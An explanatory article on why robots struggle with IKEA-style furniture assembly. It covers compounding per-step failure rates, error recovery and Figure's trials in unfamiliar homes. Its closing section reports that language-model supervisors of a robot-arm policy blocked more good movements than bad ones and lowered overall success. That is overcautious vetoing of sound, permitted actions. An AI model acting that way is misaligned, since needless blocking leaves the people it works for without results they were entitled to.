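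A short sentence can be enough help for a person, who fills in these details by sight and touch, but a robot has to get them from its own sensors and training. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), Epoch AI's February review of robot abilities, puts IKEA assembly in the lowest of five categories, "early research stage". To meet the review's standard, a robot would have to build a piece comparable to the NORDKISA dressing table in at most four times as long as an average person needs, without having trained on that furniture model.

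The closest attempt they found was a robot at Berkeley that held planks in position for a simple shelf while a person did all the screwing. The robot could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles to make it easier to grip. *FurnitureBench* (2023), a test with real robots and 3D-printed furniture inspired by IKEA's, had already identified inserting and screwing as difficult skills to learn. The learning methods it evaluated on full assembly completed at most 2 of 12 subtasks on average.

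Assembly is easier to automate when the product is simple. *Robot, make me a chair* (Zewe, 2025) describes a system from MIT and other institutions in which a user types a request for a chair and a robot assembles it, adding panels to the seat if asked. The system is for simple objects made of several components, while an IKEA bookcase has small screws and close-fitting holes meant for human hands.

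### Why long tasks fail more often

Rivière and Denain find that robots become less reliable as tasks gain steps and settings become more varied. Roboticists they interviewed said warehouse robots pick up and put down items with over 99% reliability. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. Google DeepMind's robot tied shoelaces 70% of the time in an easy version of the task and 40% of the time in a messier version, despite learning from 1,000 more demonstrations for the messier one.

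Much of the reason longer builds are harder is that each added part is another chance to fail. The BILLY bookcase has 48 parts. If a robot places each part correctly 99% of the time and can't recover from a failure, it finishes the bookcase 62% of the time (0.99⁴⁸). At 95% per part, it finishes only 9% of the time.

Error detection can greatly improve these odds. If the robot with 95% reliability notices every failed placement and can retry each one once, with the same chance of success, it finishes 89% of its bookcases. If it notices only half of its failures, it finishes 28%. So the skill FAB measures could be useful to a robot that can also undo its mistakes. Rivière and Denain expect general-purpose models to take on more of this kind of work, such as tracking progress through a plan, while other systems control the movements.

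Slow answers could also be less of a problem for a robot than for a person. The review puts robots at typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but doesn't treat speed as the main obstacle, because a household robot can work while its owner does something else. Thirteen pauses of three minutes would matter little to an owner who is out for the afternoon.

The review is ten months old, and robots have surprised experts before. One task it covers, inserting and turning a key, comes from a set of "Robot Olympics" challenges. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist behind the challenges admits he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with vision and simple grippers. Physical Intelligence's robots learned key insertion, which had seemed to require a sense of force, from video demonstrations alone. But Rivière and Denain put the company's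 average success rate on the challenges at around 52% and saw no evidence that the robot could open other locks.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

The robotics company Figure has since tested whether learned skills carry over to new places. In September 2026 it reported that humanoid robots running its Helix 2.5 model completed 56% of household trials in 30 homes they had never entered, compared with 9% without pretraining on Index, Figure's large dataset of human behaviour. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese report, gives the count as 237 successes in 420 trials and describes the evaluation as blind. If the trials were independent, the 95% interval for the success rate would be about 52% to 61%.

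The robots tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, Figure gave no partial credit and counted any safety intervention by a person as a failure. Tidying meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys. If the robots succeeded at tidying at their overall rate of 56%, they would have handled each toy correctly about 96% of the time. Robots can therefore perform individual actions quite reliably and still fail many whole tasks.

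The jump from 9% to 56% shows the effect of pretraining, not progress over time, because both results come from the same hardware, model design and task data. The robots had also trained on these chores elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were unfamiliar (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

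The result is encouraging for furniture assembly in one respect, because a robot that assembles bookcases in people's homes will also have to cope with unfamiliar rooms. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes the robot in Figure's video failing to grasp an object and trying again from a different angle, which is the kind of recovery that long tasks need. It also reports that folding four towels took more than five minutes. But none of the three chores involves a screw, and assembly needs more precision than folding, since a one-centimetre error that is acceptable in a folded towel would keep a peg out of its hole.

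### When a good judge makes a robot worse

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot through ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises every task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested on ten new scenes. Unlike FAB, this benchmark requires the model to act on its judgements and deal with the consequences.

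Anthropic has tested a setup closer to a combined checker and builder. Language models supervised a vision-language-action policy, a system trained to turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements of a robot arm. Newer models were better at recognising when a proposed movement would fail, but the robot still did worse overall with a supervisor than with the policy alone. The loss was large with earlier models, and the best current ones have eliminated most of it. However, the strongest models improved results on tasks the policy couldn't do alone.

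False alarms could explain this pattern. When a policy usually succeeds, most of its proposed movements are good, so even a good supervisor may block more good movements than bad ones, like the checker in the top rows of the table. An objection is more likely to be right when the policy usually fails, and blocking a movement then does little harm.
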